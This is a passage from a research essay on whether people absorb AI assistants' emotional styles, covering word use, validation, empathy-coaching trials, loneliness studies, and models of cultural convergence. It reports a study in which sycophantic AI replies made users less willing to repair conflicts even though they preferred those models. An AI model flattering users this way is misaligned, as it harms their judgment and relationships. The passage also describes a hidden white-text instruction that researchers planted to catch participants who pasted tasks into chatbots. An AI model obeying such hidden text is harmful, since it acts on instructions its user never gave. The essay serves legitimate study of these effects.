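The use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024. By then people were publicly discussing the word as a sign of machine writing, and OpenAI had just made a newer model, GPT-4o, free to use. Successive OpenAI models also used the word less. The odds of finding "delve" were about 380 times as high in research abstracts edited by GPT-3.5-turbo as in the originals. The ratio was about 100 for GPT-4-turbo, about 40 for GPT-4o, and 0.7 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 used the word less than people did.

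If people had only been seeing "delve" less often, we would expect their use of it to return to its old level. Their use instead fell well below that level, which suggests that some of them were avoiding the word, although GPT-5's own avoidance of it may have contributed in the most recent months. Yakura and colleagues point out that words signal which group a speaker belongs to. Someone who says "delve" now risks sounding as if they rely on a chatbot for their words.

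Publicity seems to have affected whether people kept picking up words ChatGPT uses often. Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, cites research in which less-discussed words, such as "significant," kept spreading while "delve" declined. She also ran an experiment at the University of Amsterdam on how long people can keep trying to sound unlike a machine. Each participant edited a news article to make it read more convincingly as human writing, and the next participant in the chain did the same with the edited version. They were competing against a simulated language model that had already incorporated earlier editors' tricks.

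Participants in every chain kept finding changes that they thought made the text seem more human. But the articles' vocabulary became steadily less varied, while sentence complexity showed no comparable trend. The experiment shows this only for texts that many people edited in turn, and the editors couldn't coordinate on new expressions as a group of friends might. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that avoiding AI-sounding language would restore the earlier variety.

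### Whether people would notice constant validation

Users might pick up an assistant's habit of validation, which means telling people that their feelings make sense. They could easily drop a stock phrase such as "your feelings are completely valid," as they dropped "delve," because it is easy to spot and mock. But they could stop using the phrase and keep the habit, which is harder to spot because a person can acknowledge a friend's feelings before saying anything else and word it differently every time.

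People also have less reason to stop validating others than to stop saying "delve", which has substitutes, because a friend may appreciate being validated. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic replies from AI models could make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, yet people trusted and preferred the models that gave them. The finding concerns agreement from a machine, and friends might still get tired of someone who agrees with everything.

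How noticeable the habit is probably depends on where a person lives. People the student knows in Minneapolis may see a careful acknowledgment of feelings as good manners, while the driver's relatives in Naples would notice it at once. If so, people would reject an assistant's habits fastest where those habits differ most from local ones, which would limit convergence between cultures. Researchers have not yet tested any of this.

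One experiment suggests that people can learn an emotional habit without copying the words that go with it. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 Americans to comfort a chatbot playing someone in trouble, such as a person who had lost a job or had a relative with cancer. Each participant had three four-minute conversations. Between conversations, some received written feedback from an AI coach, some watched two very short videos of a human coach, some got both, and a control group got neither.

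A language model scored the participants on six behaviors. It added points for encouraging the other person to say more, validating their emotions and showing understanding, and subtracted points for giving unsolicited advice, dismissing emotions and turning the conversation to oneself. The AI coach raised the total score by about one standard deviation relative to the control group, and the videos raised it by about half that. After coaching, the share of participants' messages that validated emotions rose by 3 to 4 percentage points, while the share that gave advice fell by 4 to 5. When 150 other people compared pairs of conversations, they tended to prefer the one with the higher score, especially when the scores were far apart.

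The coach seems to have taught participants what to do more than what to say. They used one of its recommended phrases in full in only 1.3% of the conversations that followed AI coaching alone, although about a quarter contained a three-word fragment such as "it sounds like." An AI-writing detector was no more likely to flag coached participants than uncoached ones.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that coaching did not homogenize people's responses. Their main measure, novelty, is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a message and the most similar message by another participant in the same situation, so a score near 0 means that someone else wrote nearly the same thing. In the third conversation, novelty was 0.024 lower among people who had received both kinds of coaching than in the control group. It was 0.011 lower among those with only the AI coach, a difference that could be due to chance.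 Both differences are small compared with the gap between people and models.

| Who wrote the supportive messages | Average novelty |
|---|---|
| Language models | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| People in the top tenth for empathy | 0.35 to 0.38 |
| People chosen at random | 0.44 |
| People in the bottom tenth for empathy | 0.45 to 0.49 |

However, the people who scored best were more alike than people in general, so training that moved many more people into the top group might make them more alike too. Novelty also measures differences in the content of messages, not in how people handle a feeling. If everyone learned to validate and stopped giving advice, they could all comfort one another in the same way while still using different sentences. The scoring would also penalize an aunt who shows love by telling her niece exactly what to do.

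The experiment is the best evidence that people can take up an emotional habit from an AI system and use it in a later conversation without the system's help. But the coach was there to teach them, the later conversations took place in the same session, and a chatbot always played the person in trouble. In the control group, which practiced without feedback, only 2.9% improved by more than measurement error would explain, so participants learned little from merely talking with a language model. However, the chatbot they practiced with was playing someone in distress, so it gave them no comforting manner to copy.

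The study also separates showing empathy from feeling it. Participants' self-rated empathy explained less than half a percent of the variation in their scores for showing empathy. If the same applies to other habits, an assistant could change how people express concern without changing how much they care.

Being comforted by a chatbot doesn't necessarily teach people to comfort in return. *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a chatbot, texting another student or keeping a journal. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. If people automatically imitated the empathy they received, students should have shown more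 of it to the chatbot. Perhaps people see little point in comforting a machine, in which case they might still use what they learned from it to comfort a friend.

### Tone and judgment that carry over

Besides imitating an assistant, people may start to treat other people the way they have been treating it. In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) had American supervisors use ChatGPT to write a public statement for a toy company whose product had made children ill, and then to get advice on a related dilemma. When asking for improvements, some had to praise ChatGPT and encourage it to feel proud, some had to blame it and tell it to feel ashamed, some had to express anger at it, and some had to stay neutral.

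Afterward, participants wrote an email, without AI, to an imaginary employee who had forgotten to test a product. To detect anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious." They discarded 19 emails that contained the word, leaving 151. Raters gave emails by people who had blamed ChatGPT higher average scores than those by people who had praised it for negative emotion (2.21 against 1.38), hostility (2.08 against 1.21) and disappointment (2.78 against 1.61).

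The results differed significantly between blame and praise, but not between either of them and a neutral tone, so blaming ChatGPT may have made people harsher, praising it may have made them gentler, or both. The tasks were also very similar, so someone who has just scolded a program for poor work may keep scolding when an employee confesses to a mistake.

The result is relevant to internalization because people carried a tone from one conversation into another. But the researchers had assigned people that tone, and the study measured no effect of ChatGPT's own style. An assistant could influence users indirectly by drawing out one tone more than another. Its steady politeness might encourage them to be polite, or it might equally teach them that rudeness has no consequences, because an assistant doesn't sulk or cut off contact.

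In a 2026 paper in *AI & Society*, described by ScienceAlert, Selcen Ozturkcan and colleagues propose a related idea called "robotoid humanness." They suggest that people who often deal with customer-service robots drop their quirks and become more predictable because the machines respond best to that, and that in time this becomes part of how people see themselves. The paper is entirely theoretical and offers no data on whether the change occurs.

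An AI system can also shift how people judge emotion. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports an experiment in which 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, and it exaggerated the bias, choosing "sad" 65% of the time.

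New participants then judged other groups of faces. After each judgment, they saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. Before they had seen any of its answers, they chose "sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they started seeing them, they chose "sad" 56.3% of the time in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the classifier's answer for the same faces. That figure rose from 51% in the first block of trials to 61% in the last. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's did not become more biased.

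Glickman and Sharot attribute the difference partly to the fact that an AI system's judgments vary less than people's, which makes its bias easier to learn. People might similarly learn to assume good intentions from an assistant that always does. If the teacher kept showing it curt messages from her family and it kept interpreting them as clumsy rather than unkind, she might start reading them that way herself, which would be a learned form of reappraisal.

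However, the experiment differs greatly from that situation. It used an image classifier rather than a conversational assistant, and participants judged strangers' faces without expressing anything themselves. They also saw the classifier's answers until the end, so the experiment doesn't show whether what they learned during the task would persist without the AI.

### Trials that last weeks

Longer trials are closer to ordinary use. In the largest, a French trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026, *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*) asked a randomly chosen group of adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*). The people in the first group found the conversations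 pleasant, but they became lonelier and less satisfied with their lives, reported more depressed feelings, and ate more dinners alone.

This is good evidence that regular personal conversations with an assistant can change what people do when they aren't using it, but we can learn little from it about emotional style. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), lists loneliness, life satisfaction, happiness, relationships and meals alone among its outcomes, but no measure of emotional expression, reappraisal or suppression. The researchers also chose not to collect the conversations, so they can't check whether anyone began to sound like an assistant. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination (repetitive dwelling on a problem). That would be a change in emotion regulation, but Fréget was guessing at the cause,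 and the trial did not measure it.

The 2025 trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab compared voice with text also lasted four weeks. Its 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and the researchers randomly assigned them to voice or text and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse on all four, but this may be because lonely people used it more.

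Over the four weeks, participants as a whole reported slightly less loneliness and slightly less socializing. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that these effects were small. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, the trial can't show how they would have changed without it. Its four main outcomes also didn't include the ways people regulate emotion.

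Studies that do measure regulation are much smaller. For *Moodie*, Tsai, Cherng and Liao (2026) recruited 21 people in Taiwan prone to the fear of missing out, the worry that others are enjoying something without them. Ten talked to a chatbot designed for this problem and eleven to ordinary GPT-4o, for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. Before and after that week, they filled in a questionnaire about nine ways of dealing with bad experiences. Both groups reported blaming themselves less and ruminating less, with no significant difference between the chatbots.

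Participants in this trial did report a change in emotion regulation after a week with a general-purpose model, but the trial had no group without a chatbot. The researchers selected people who scored high on fear of missing out, and people selected at a bad time tend to feel better later anyway. Thinking about the problem every day for a week could also have helped. The result is encouraging for the participants, but it is weak evidence that they internalized anything from the model.

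Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that guides people through reappraising a stressful situation in a single session. Their preprint, *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, reports that users' messages became less negative between the first and last thirds of the conversation. Some of that change may come from the exercise itself, if people first describe the problem and then look for a better way to see it. To show internalization, the researchers would have to find that the same people reappraised on their own when the next problem came up.

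Evidence is mixed on whether using chatbots more leads people to tell them more private thoughts and feelings. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who used social chatbots more intensively at the start disclosed more to them later. This is a correlation, and people who like confiding in chatbots may have used them more from the beginning. In an older study described in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Croes and Antheunis (2021) had 118 people get to know a chatbot called Mitsuku over three weeks, and the participants disclosed less as time went on. Mitsuku predates today's assistants, and its users may have run out of interesting things to say to it.

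Both studies measure what people tell a chatbot, but people could tell a chatbot more while telling their friends less. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) looks more directly at whom people prefer to confide in. After a conversation with an AI or a human partner, participants said whom they would rather talk to about a significant emotional experience and how much they wanted to share emotions with each. The study concludes that AI support shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose it. Preferring a different listener could lead to a new way of expressing emotion, though it isn't one in itself. For example, the teacher's relatives can't teach her their way of handling a quarrel if she never tells them about it.

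### What a decisive experiment would need

A proper test of internalization could borrow the design of the picture game, which worked because different people were exposed to different words. A trial on emotion could randomly give some people a warm, validating assistant and others a more reserved one, while a third group used no assistant for personal matters. Comparing the first two groups would separate the effect of an assistant's style from the effect of talking about one's problems every day.

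The trial should last months, and the important measurements should capture how participants behave with other people after they stop using the assistant, both immediately and some weeks later. Participants could keep diaries, record conversations with consenting relatives, or write to friends without the assistant's help. Raters who don't know which assistant each participant used could then score this material for warmth, validation and disclosure. Questionnaires would cover reappraisal and suppression, which observers can't see. The sample should include places such as Japan and southern Italy, where many people's habits probably differ from the assistant's, because people who already sound like the assistant have no new habits to pick up from it.

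Having two styles also makes it possible to say how much people internalize. Suppose each person moves a fraction k of the way from their own style toward the assistant's and stays there after it is gone. Random assignment ensures that the groups start out about the same on average. If t₁ and t₂ are the two assistants' styles, and m₁ and m₂ are the averages of the two groups afterward, then:

k = (m₁ − m₂) / (t₁ − t₂)

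Suppose the two assistants score 5 and 3 for warmth, and a month after the trial, the messages their users write unaided average 4.2 and 4.0. Then k is the 0.2-point difference between the users divided by the 2-point difference between the assistants, or 0.1. If everyone moved a tenth of the way toward a single shared style, the variance among them would fall to 0.9², or 81%, of what it was.

That is a modest change, and a trial would need many people to detect it. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, researchers would need about 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 4.2 and 4.0. They would need about 700 per group for the same chance of detecting the fall in variance compared with the group that used no assistant. A trial could therefore be large enough to show that people keep an assistant's habits but too small to show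 that people have become more alike.

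## How individual changes could become a population norm

The fifth premise is that an assistant's style spreads through a group faster than the group's members can restore their local norms. The bus driver's relatives restore theirs when they tease him out of writing measured messages. Researchers have not yet shown that assistants change any group's emotion norms. The evidence consists of theory, simulations, and experiments in which groups describe shapes or solve problems.

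Most of the theory comes from research on cultural evolution, or how habits, beliefs and skills spread and change. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Machine culture* that AI affects all three processes involved: variation, transmission and selection. An assistant can suggest a kind of apology that nobody in a family has used before (variation), pass it on to millions of people (transmission), and make some replies easier to send than others (selection).

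### Who learns from whom

In a 1981 book, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman modeled mathematically how a culture depends on whom its members learn from. The Cultural Evolution Society calls learning from parents vertical transmission, learning from peers horizontal, and learning from other members of the parents' generation oblique. Vertical transmission is slow because a new habit spreads only as parents raise children, while peers can pass one on within a week.

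In one-to-many transmission, many people learn from the same source, as when a village has a single teacher. The village may become quite uniform, but it can still differ from the next village, which has a different teacher. If people in both villages learned from the same assistant instead, that source of difference would disappear.

Theorists long expected one-to-many transmission to change cultures very quickly. Later mathematical work suggests that it isn't necessarily faster when people are indifferent between the old habit and the new one. It has a clearer advantage in spreading habits that people would otherwise tend to drop. An assistant might therefore have the most effect on the spread of an emotional style that users' relatives find slightly cold, because it would keep reintroducing the style as they discouraged it.

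As Yakura and colleagues point out, an assistant writes a new reply for each person in a private conversation, which makes it more like oral tradition than print. It therefore differs from a broadcaster, which sends everyone the same text, but its replies all come from the same model, so the same tendencies recur. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) argues that machines with such unfamiliar ways of transmitting culture will introduce new cultural dynamics as well as speed up existing ones.

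Learning from a machine can also make people more inventive. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the quality of professional players' decisions in the board game Go had barely improved since 1950, then suddenly rose after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Players copied some of AlphaGo's moves, but they also developed moves unlike AlphaGo's or those of earlier players. However, Go players find out whether an experiment worked when they win or lose, and a family quarrel rarely has such a clear result.

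People seem more likely to keep a habit they learned from an AI system after the system is gone if they can easily pass it on. In an experiment described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*, people imitated an AI system's unintuitive but better solutions, but later learners did not adopt them. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) tested whether mach

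 strategies would last, using 30 populations that each had five generations of eight members. Half of the populations had three machines in the first generation. The strategies remained after the machines were gone when people rarely found them on their own but could easily learn and transmit them.

Saying calmly that a joke hurt is easy to learn. But the strategies in these experiments solved a problem better than the alternatives did, whereas the relatives of the teacher in Osaka might not approve of a frank message.

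### Which habits people copy

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who developed much of the theory of cultural evolution in the 1980s, described biases in what and whom people copy. One is conformist bias, the tendency to copy common behavior disproportionately often. If 70% of a family sulks after an insult and 30% shouts, a newcomer with this bias is more than 70% likely to learn to sulk. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) gives the example of a couple looking for a calm restaurant who pass several and end up queueing for the busiest one.

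Conformist bias protects local norms at first, because new habits start out in the minority. The assistant is only one source, and its conversations are private, so users can't see how many other people received the same advice. But they do see messages from relatives and colleagues. If assistants have edited half of those messages, the assistant's style may look like what everyone does even when few people have internalized it. Conformist bias would then start to favor that style.

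Prestige bias means copying people whom others respect. It is unclear how this applies to an assistant, which has no standing in a family. Yakura and colleagues suggest that the cues people usually use to judge a source, such as its expertise or past accuracy, may work less well for language models because their wording sounds articulate and authoritative. Prestige could also spread an assistant's style indirectly. If an admired aunt starts sending measured messages that an assistant wrote, her nieces may copy her without using an assistant themselves.

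The anthropologist Dan Sperber emphasized a different process, cultural attraction. People seldom copy exactly, and when many of them alter what they learn in the same direction, different versions drift toward a common form, or attractor. *Technohybridism* (2026) places this idea in the same line of research as machine culture. An assistant fits the description well because it tends to change the messages it rewrites in similar ways. Twenty relatives could write different angry notes and end up with much the same draft, without admiring the assistant or trying to imitate it. But people also have attractors of their own, so the driver might make a calm draft more forceful before he sends it.

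### A tug-of-war between the assistant and the local norm

A simple model shows when these influences would make groups converge. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the strengths of the two pulls. Let x be a person's expressiveness on the earlier six-point scale. In each round, which could be a month, the person moves a fraction a of the way toward the assistant's style m and a fraction b of the way toward the local norm c:

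new x = x + a(m − x) + b(c − x)

If c never changes, the two pulls eventually balance, and the person's style settles at:

x = (am + bc) / (a + b)

Suppose a is 0.05, b is 0.20, and the assistant's style is 5. A reserved culture with a norm of 2 settles at 2.6, and an expressive culture with a norm of 4 settles at 4.2. The gap between them shrinks from 2 points to 1.6 and stays there, however long people keep using the assistant.

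Now suppose that the local norm, c, is just the group's current average. The pull toward c still draws unusual members toward the rest, but it can't stop the average from moving, because the b term cancels out across the group. The average therefore moves a fraction a of the way toward the assistant in every round. The gap is multiplied by (1 − a) each time, so after 20 rounds it is 2 × 0.95²⁰, or about 0.72 points, and it keeps shrinking toward zero.

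Real norms probably lie in between. The table shows what happens if the local pull is partly toward a fixed tradition and partly toward what people currently do.

| Part of the local pull that is fixed | Gap after 20 rounds | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| A quarter | 1.12 | 1.00 |
| A tenth | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| None | 0.72 | 0 |

The outcome therefore depends mainly on whether local norms have anchors, which are influences that keep teaching the old style regardless of how people behave now. In this model, even a weak anchor prevents complete convergence. Scripture and funeral rites can keep prescribing how to mourn after habits have changed. Old novels still show readers how characters quarreled and made up. A bereavement leave law sets aside time for employees to grieve but doesn't prescribe how they show it.

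Families preserve older norms less reliably. Most of today's parents learned how to argue before assistants existed, and they can teach their children to argue the same way. Their grandchildren may learn from people who grew up with assistants, in which case the family's norm follows current behavior a generation or so later. Written traditions last longer, but they influence only people who read them, and someone who asks an assistant what a scripture says about forgiveness may get the answer in the assistant's tone.

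Strong anchors might explain why the differences between countries have persisted despite a shared shift toward individualism. But that shift is in values, not emotional expression. Earlier media that spread a shared emotional style are a closer comparison.

The model is much less informative about variety within a group. In it, all the members would eventually become identical even without an assistant, because it leaves out the differences in temperament and experience that keep real people from becoming alike.

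### When a slightly stronger pull changes the outcome

In the tug-of-war with a fixed norm, a slightly stronger assistant produces a slightly larger shift. Conformist bias can create a tipping point instead. Suppose members of a family either state a hurt calmly or do something else, and let p be the share who state it calmly. In a standard equation for conformist bias, p changes in each round by:

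Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

D is the strength of the bias, from 0 to 1. The change is negative while p is below half, so the family pushes the new habit back. Now let the assistant also win over a fraction a of the remaining members in each round, which adds a(1 − p). The total change is:

(1 − p)[a − Dp(1 − 2p)]

The largest value of p(1 − 2p) is 1/8, when a quarter of the family has the habit. The habit can therefore spread from nobody to everybody only if a is greater than D/8.

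If D is 0.5, the threshold is 0.0625, so the habit stalls at about 14% of the family when a is 0.05 but eventually reaches everyone when a is 0.07. Once more than half have adopted it, conformist bias favors it, so it would survive even if the family stopped using assistants. These numbers are again only illustrative, but they show that researchers couldn't predict the outcome from a small effect in the first few years.

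*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found an uneven response, in an experiment with mixed groups of people and AI agents. Each group's 24 members described the same abstract figure, a tangram, for 40 rounds. In each round, they worked in random pairs, then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two descriptions were. The table shows how alike the group's final descriptions were, as measured by an embedding model.

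| Share of AI agents | Average similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

With a few agents, the group agreed more closely than people did without agents, and it used human-style descriptions, with words such as "rabbit" and "sit." When agents made up one third or one half of the group, agreement was weaker because neither side fully adapted to the other. When they made up 75%, the group agreed closely again, but it used the agents' style of description, which listed triangles and squares.

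Afterward, the researchers showed participants some of their exchanges and asked how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. People were generally less willing if they thought the partner was an AI, but more willing if the description was close to the group's norm. In the group with the most agents, people were instead more willing if they thought the partner was an AI. Yet they agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with the fewest agents did with theirs, so they seem to have conformed without being persuaded.

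Judging by the participant counts, the study had only one group at each proportion, so some of the ups and downs may reflect who happened to be in which group. The result also depended on the model. When Chen and colleagues repeated the one-third condition with a smaller model whose descriptions were less consistent, similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73.

People have little at stake in the name of a tangram, but they may defend a way of mourning for years. The agents also took part as members of the group, while an assistant usually just helps the person who sends the message. That difference matters less if people send drafts unchanged, because their relatives then read and answer the assistant's words.

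### How the style could reach people who never use an assistant

Yakura and colleagues simulated how a word could spread beyond a chatbot's own users. Their network had 2,000 speakers, each with about six contacts, and 10% of them initially preferred the word. At each step, one randomly chosen speaker copied a random contact's preference. Once in 200 times, the speaker instead returned to a default, with a 10% chance of preferring the word.

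The researchers then added a hub that always used the word, as a chatbot might, and connected it to between 0.5% and 10% of the speakers. For comparison, they ran the simulation with one speaker who never gave up the word but had only the usual number of contacts. The hub made the word far more common than that speaker did, including among speakers not directly connected to the hub.

How far the word spreads depends heavily on how often speakers return to the default, which acts as an anchor. By a rough calculation, a hub connected to 10% of the speakers would raise the word's share from 10% to about three-quarters under the study's settings, in which speakers return to the default once in 200 times. If they returned to it once in five times, the share would rise only to about 15%. The simulation shows that an assistant's habits can spread to people who don't use one if anchors are weak,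 but it provides no evidence about how weak they are. It also treats every word as equally acceptable and leaves out social penalties such as teasing.

### Variety can rise before it falls

Convergence may be hard to see while only part of a population uses assistants. Suppose people's expressiveness has a standard deviation of 1, and using a particular assistant moves each person halfway toward its style, a single time. If everyone uses that assistant, the differences between people halve, and the variance falls from 1 to 0.25.

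If only half the population uses the assistant, the population can become more varied, because users move away from non-users as they become more like each other. Suppose the assistant's style is 3 standard deviations above the original average and each user moves halfway towards it. The users' average rises by 1.5 and their variance falls to 0.25, while the non-users' variance stays at 1. The average variance within the two halves is therefore 0.625. Each half's average is now 0.75 from the overall average, which adds 0.75², or about 0.56. The total variance is about 1.19, up from 1.

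| Share of people using the assistant | Variance if its style is 3 standard deviations away | Variance if its style is 1 standard deviation away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.23 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| 75% | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rise occurs only when the assistant's style is far from the average. Three standard deviations is extreme, since only about one person in 700 would be that expressive. The early rise would also be smaller if the first users already sounded like the assistant.

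Unequal adoption can have a similar effect on the gap between cultures. Suppose the two cultures average 2 and 4 and the assistant's style is 5. If only the expressive culture uses the assistant and moves halfway toward its style, the gap widens from 2 points to 2.5. If only the reserved culture does the same, the gap shrinks to 0.5. Which countries adopt assistants first could therefore determine whether cultures initially seem to converge or diverge.

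### Personalization, rival assistants and group identity

Personalization could counteract the pull toward a shared style. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, analyze a more general version of these competing pulls for writing style, in which each writer has a fixed preferred style. If everyone uses the same unchanging model and conforms to it to the same degree, λ, the differences between writers shrink to 1 − λ times their original size. In the example with a fixed norm, λ is a / (a + b), or 0.2, so the gap again shrinks from 2 points to 1.6.

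Now suppose each writer's model keeps adapting, with a share ρ of the new material coming from that writer and the rest from everyone. The fraction of the differences that remains is then:

(1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

The gap shrinks only to about 1.78 if half of the material comes from the writer, and stays at 2 if all of it does. Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers. After 200 steps, their measure of diversity was 0.057 with no personalization and 0.171 with full personalization. They chose the settings to compare the mechanisms, not to forecast outcomes.

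Personalization protects variety when writers have fixed preferences that the model can learn. The protection would be weaker for people without a settled style, such as a teenager who has always asked an assistant how to apologize. Personalization also has to cover how an assistant handles feelings. An assistant that remembers the name of a user's cousin but still advises everyone to disclose their feelings calmly would preserve little emotional variety.

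Competition between companies protects variety only under certain conditions. Suppose half of each country uses an assistant with a style of 4.5 and the other half uses one with a style of 5.5. The average pull is the same in both countries, so with the fixed norms used earlier, the gap between them still shrinks to 1.6 points. Within each country, the two groups of users end up only 0.2 points apart.

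The gap would stay at 2 if each country used an assistant that matched its own norm. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that people choose among machines as well as learn from them, so assistants that suit local manners could in principle become more popular. But people may choose an assistant because it is cheap or good at coding and accept its emotional style. Assistants from different companies could also end up with similar styles if the companies train them on similar ratings of what sounds helpful.

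Group identity can reverse the pull. Podcasters used "delve" less than expected after it became known as a chatbot's word, and people might also avoid an emotional style that sounds like a machine or another culture. In the model, *a* would then be negative. If *a* were −0.05, with the same fixed norms, the gap between the two cultures would widen from 2 points to about 2.67.

People can react against a style only if they recognize it. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that the reaction may fade when most messages around a person share that style. Identity may therefore protect a local norm best in the early years, while an assistant's style still stands out.

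### Models that learn from text they have already shaped

Assistants' styles also change, partly because developers train new models on recent writing. If people wrote that text with assistants, or had picked up assistants' habits, each new model learns partly from earlier models' output or influence. Researchers have worried that models trained on such text would lose variety, but many expected original human language to stay independent of the models and help preserve it. Yakura and colleagues argue that it can no longer do so, because words typical of ChatGPT have entered unscripted speech.

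In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Guo, Wu and Yiu tested an extreme version of this loop. They had two small language models generate 50,000 passages, trained a fresh copy of each model on its passages, and repeated this for ten generations. As the theory of cultural transmission predicted, rare forms disappeared before common ones. The systematic link between sentence structure and meaning first strengthened, then weakened. It lasted only when the researchers kept the 70% of passages that scored best on tests of how well they communicated, rather than a random 70%.

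By analogy, unusual ways of showing a feeling would disappear first, such as the teacher's habit of showing displeasure by leaving something out. But the later generations in this experiment learned from no new human writing, while companies can add plenty. Evidence about the variety of models' text is also mixed. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) cites reasons to expect a simpler vocabulary, but also a study that found more variety in models' writing than in students'.

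Retraining doesn't necessarily make people more alike than a fixed model would. In Thejaswi and colleagues' analysis, when everyone conforms to the same degree, retraining a shared model on its users' writing changes the style they are drawn toward but not the distances between them. The tug-of-war model gives the same result because both groups feel the same pull toward m, so the gap between them doesn't depend on m, even if m changes from round to round. In simulations where some writers conformed more than others, however, retraining reduced variety faster and further.

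The loop may therefore have its largest effect on which style people converge on. In the analysis with equal conformity, the shared model settles at the average of its users' preferred styles, weighted by how much each user contributes to the training text. Training text represents humanity very unevenly, and Sourati and colleagues note that models already lean toward the norms of English-speaking, richer and socially advantaged populations. A community that writes little online would have little influence on the style its own members are drawn toward.

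## What earlier media and service scripts did to emotional style

Before AI assistants, advice manuals, employers, therapists and television each offered large numbers of people the same model of how to show or handle a feeling. Their history gives some idea of how strongly such a source can influence a group. The evidence on manuals and service jobs is about emotion, but it mostly records the instructions people received. The evidence on television is mainly about accents, and the best long-run comparison of countries is about values.

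### Advice manuals

In 1985, the historian Peter Stearns and the psychiatrist and historian Carol Stearns proposed the word "emotionology" for a society's attitudes and standards about emotion, as distinct from what its members feel. These standards can change greatly, as soldiers' stories show. According to Peter Stearns's *Problems of Historical Causation in Emotions Research*, Americans who fought in the Civil War told tales of courage or kept silent, while soldiers a hundred years later felt free to describe vivid fears.

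Stearns's *American Cool* traces the rise of a more restrained emotional style among middle-class Americans in the twentieth century, partly through manuals for parents and couples. The experts who wrote the manuals set the style, and it was aimed at home life from the start. The only pressure to follow it was readers' own wish to be good parents and spouses.

But a manual is better evidence of what its author recommended than of what readers did. A book that warned parents against anger might have calmed them, or it might have sold well because they already felt uneasy about shouting. The soldiers' stories also became more open, so Americans did not become more restrained about every emotion.

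### Scripts at work

Employers, unlike authors, can check whether people follow their advice. The sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild, who wrote about feeling rules, studied flight attendants at Delta Air Lines for her 1983 book *The Managed Heart*. Instructors taught trainees to treat the cabin as their living room and to imagine that a rude passenger might be frightened or grieving. The second technique is reappraisal. Some attendants told Hochschild that they couldn't switch off the cheerfulness after a long trip. This suggests that the job affected their private lives, but it doesn't show that they began to handle quarrels at home the way the company had taught them to handle passengers.

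Call centers later went further. *Styling the worker* (Cameron, 2000) studied seven British centers that handled matters such as train bookings, bank accounts and car insurance claims. It used interviews with twelve managers, supervisors and operators, but relied mainly on written instructions from four of the centers. Managers or outside consultants designed the style, and operators had to perform it. A company that gave out telephone numbers wanted its operators to sound as if they had been "waiting for that particular call all day," while finishing a standard call within 32 seconds.

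Some of the instructions closely resemble an AI assistant's habit of validating feelings. The car insurance company told operators to show empathy by asking whether anyone was hurt, and suggested the phrase "that must have been very distressing for you." Other instructions required operators to smile while speaking, sound warm and make small noises of acknowledgment. Cameron argues that the resulting style draws on what people commonly think of as women's speech, although companies required it of both sexes and presented it simply as good service.

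Supervisors could listen to calls without the operator knowing, and they scored recordings against checklists. Some companies also hired people to pose as customers. Some operators told Cameron that they put the supervisor's requirements ahead of the customer's because the supervisor's judgment had more immediate consequences. Operators were more likely to follow the rules when they thought someone was listening, which suggests that many were performing the style rather than internalizing it. However, Cameron could not record calls and did not study how operators talked at home.

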